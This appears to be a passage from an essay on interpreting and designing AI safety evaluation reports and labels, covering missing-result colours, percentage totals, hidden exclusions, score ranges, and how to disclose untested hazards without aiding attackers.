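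It helps to read a colour chart's key before its cells, because some charts have no colour for missing results. An untested cell then takes the background colour, which may also be the colour of a pass. A reader can check this by finding a system that is too new to have a result, or one that the text describes as untested, and looking at the colour of its cell.

A safety report that gives a percentage should also give the total it was calculated from. In Reed and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's write-up of one test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria (55%), while Anthropic's best write-up met 11 of 23 (48%). Readers can see that the percentages differ only because three more criteria applied to Anthropic's test, since Reed and colleagues print both the number of criteria met and the number that applied. If a safety report gives only "95% of tests passed", the reader should find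 out how many tests there were and whether last year's figure used the same ones.

Exclusions often appear only in an appendix or under "limitations" or "future work". Searching the document for those words and for "excluded" and "out of scope" takes a minute or two. A vague description of what was excluded is also a warning sign. For example, the limitations on MLCommons' French results for AILuminate include the sentence "Several important hazards are not included in v0.5", but the passage doesn't name them.

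That sentence also has the wrong version number, because the results are for version 1.0, which tests five categories that version 0.5 did not. The introduction describes the French results as a test in English. These are probably leftovers from earlier text, but a buyer who relied on them would misunderstand what MLCommons tested. A grade in an advertisement is even harder to check if it has no version, date or description of the system. The reader should look up the grade on the grader's site and confirm that the product on sale has the same configuration as the one tested.

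### Unread caveats, wide ranges and misuse

Experiments on consumers and headlines suggest that general warnings work poorly, and nobody has shown that buyers of AI systems read more carefully. People may therefore skip much of this detail, which is a good reason to avoid long caveats. The label has hardly any. It lists its gaps as rows in the same table as the scores, and its first line leaves out the letter grade that a hurried reader would otherwise remember.

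A grader can also shorten the label to suit its readers. France's national institute for AI evaluation recommends starting with the decision that an evaluation will inform and the results that would change it, according to a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute. For a school, the short version might list the self-harm score and the two untested hazards, with a link to the rest. Every version should include the coverage figure, since it takes only a few words.

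A range of 54 to 94 is too wide to rank the invented system against a fully tested one that scored 80, but it is still useful for some decisions. A buyer who requires at least 50 can accept the system, and one who requires 95 can reject it, without waiting for more tests. For requirements between 54 and 94, the range shows that there isn't enough evidence to decide, which a bare A would not show.

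The range also shows how much another test would reduce the uncertainty. If the system scored 80 on biological weapons, the range for its overall score would halve in width, to between 70 and 90, and rule out a D or an F. A developer that dislikes its wide range can run more tests, and a buyer can make a contract conditional on the results.

The objection about misuse is more serious, because a list of untested hazards might show attackers where to try. But "biological weapons: not tested" reveals very little. The system may have strong safeguards that this grader never checked, and an attacker can test a public chatbot directly. McCaslin and colleagues give much more specific examples of dangerous information, such as how to acquire chemical or biological weapons or complete a critical step of an attack.

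Some gaps could help attackers if published in detail, for instance if a developer had never tested its safeguards against a particular technique. The grader can then name the broad category publicly and share the detail privately. STREAM allows developers to leave out sensitive details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. For a withheld test result, the label could read "Tested, not published: reviewed by" followed by the body's name. The buyer wouldn't know the score, but would know that someone other than the developer had seen it.
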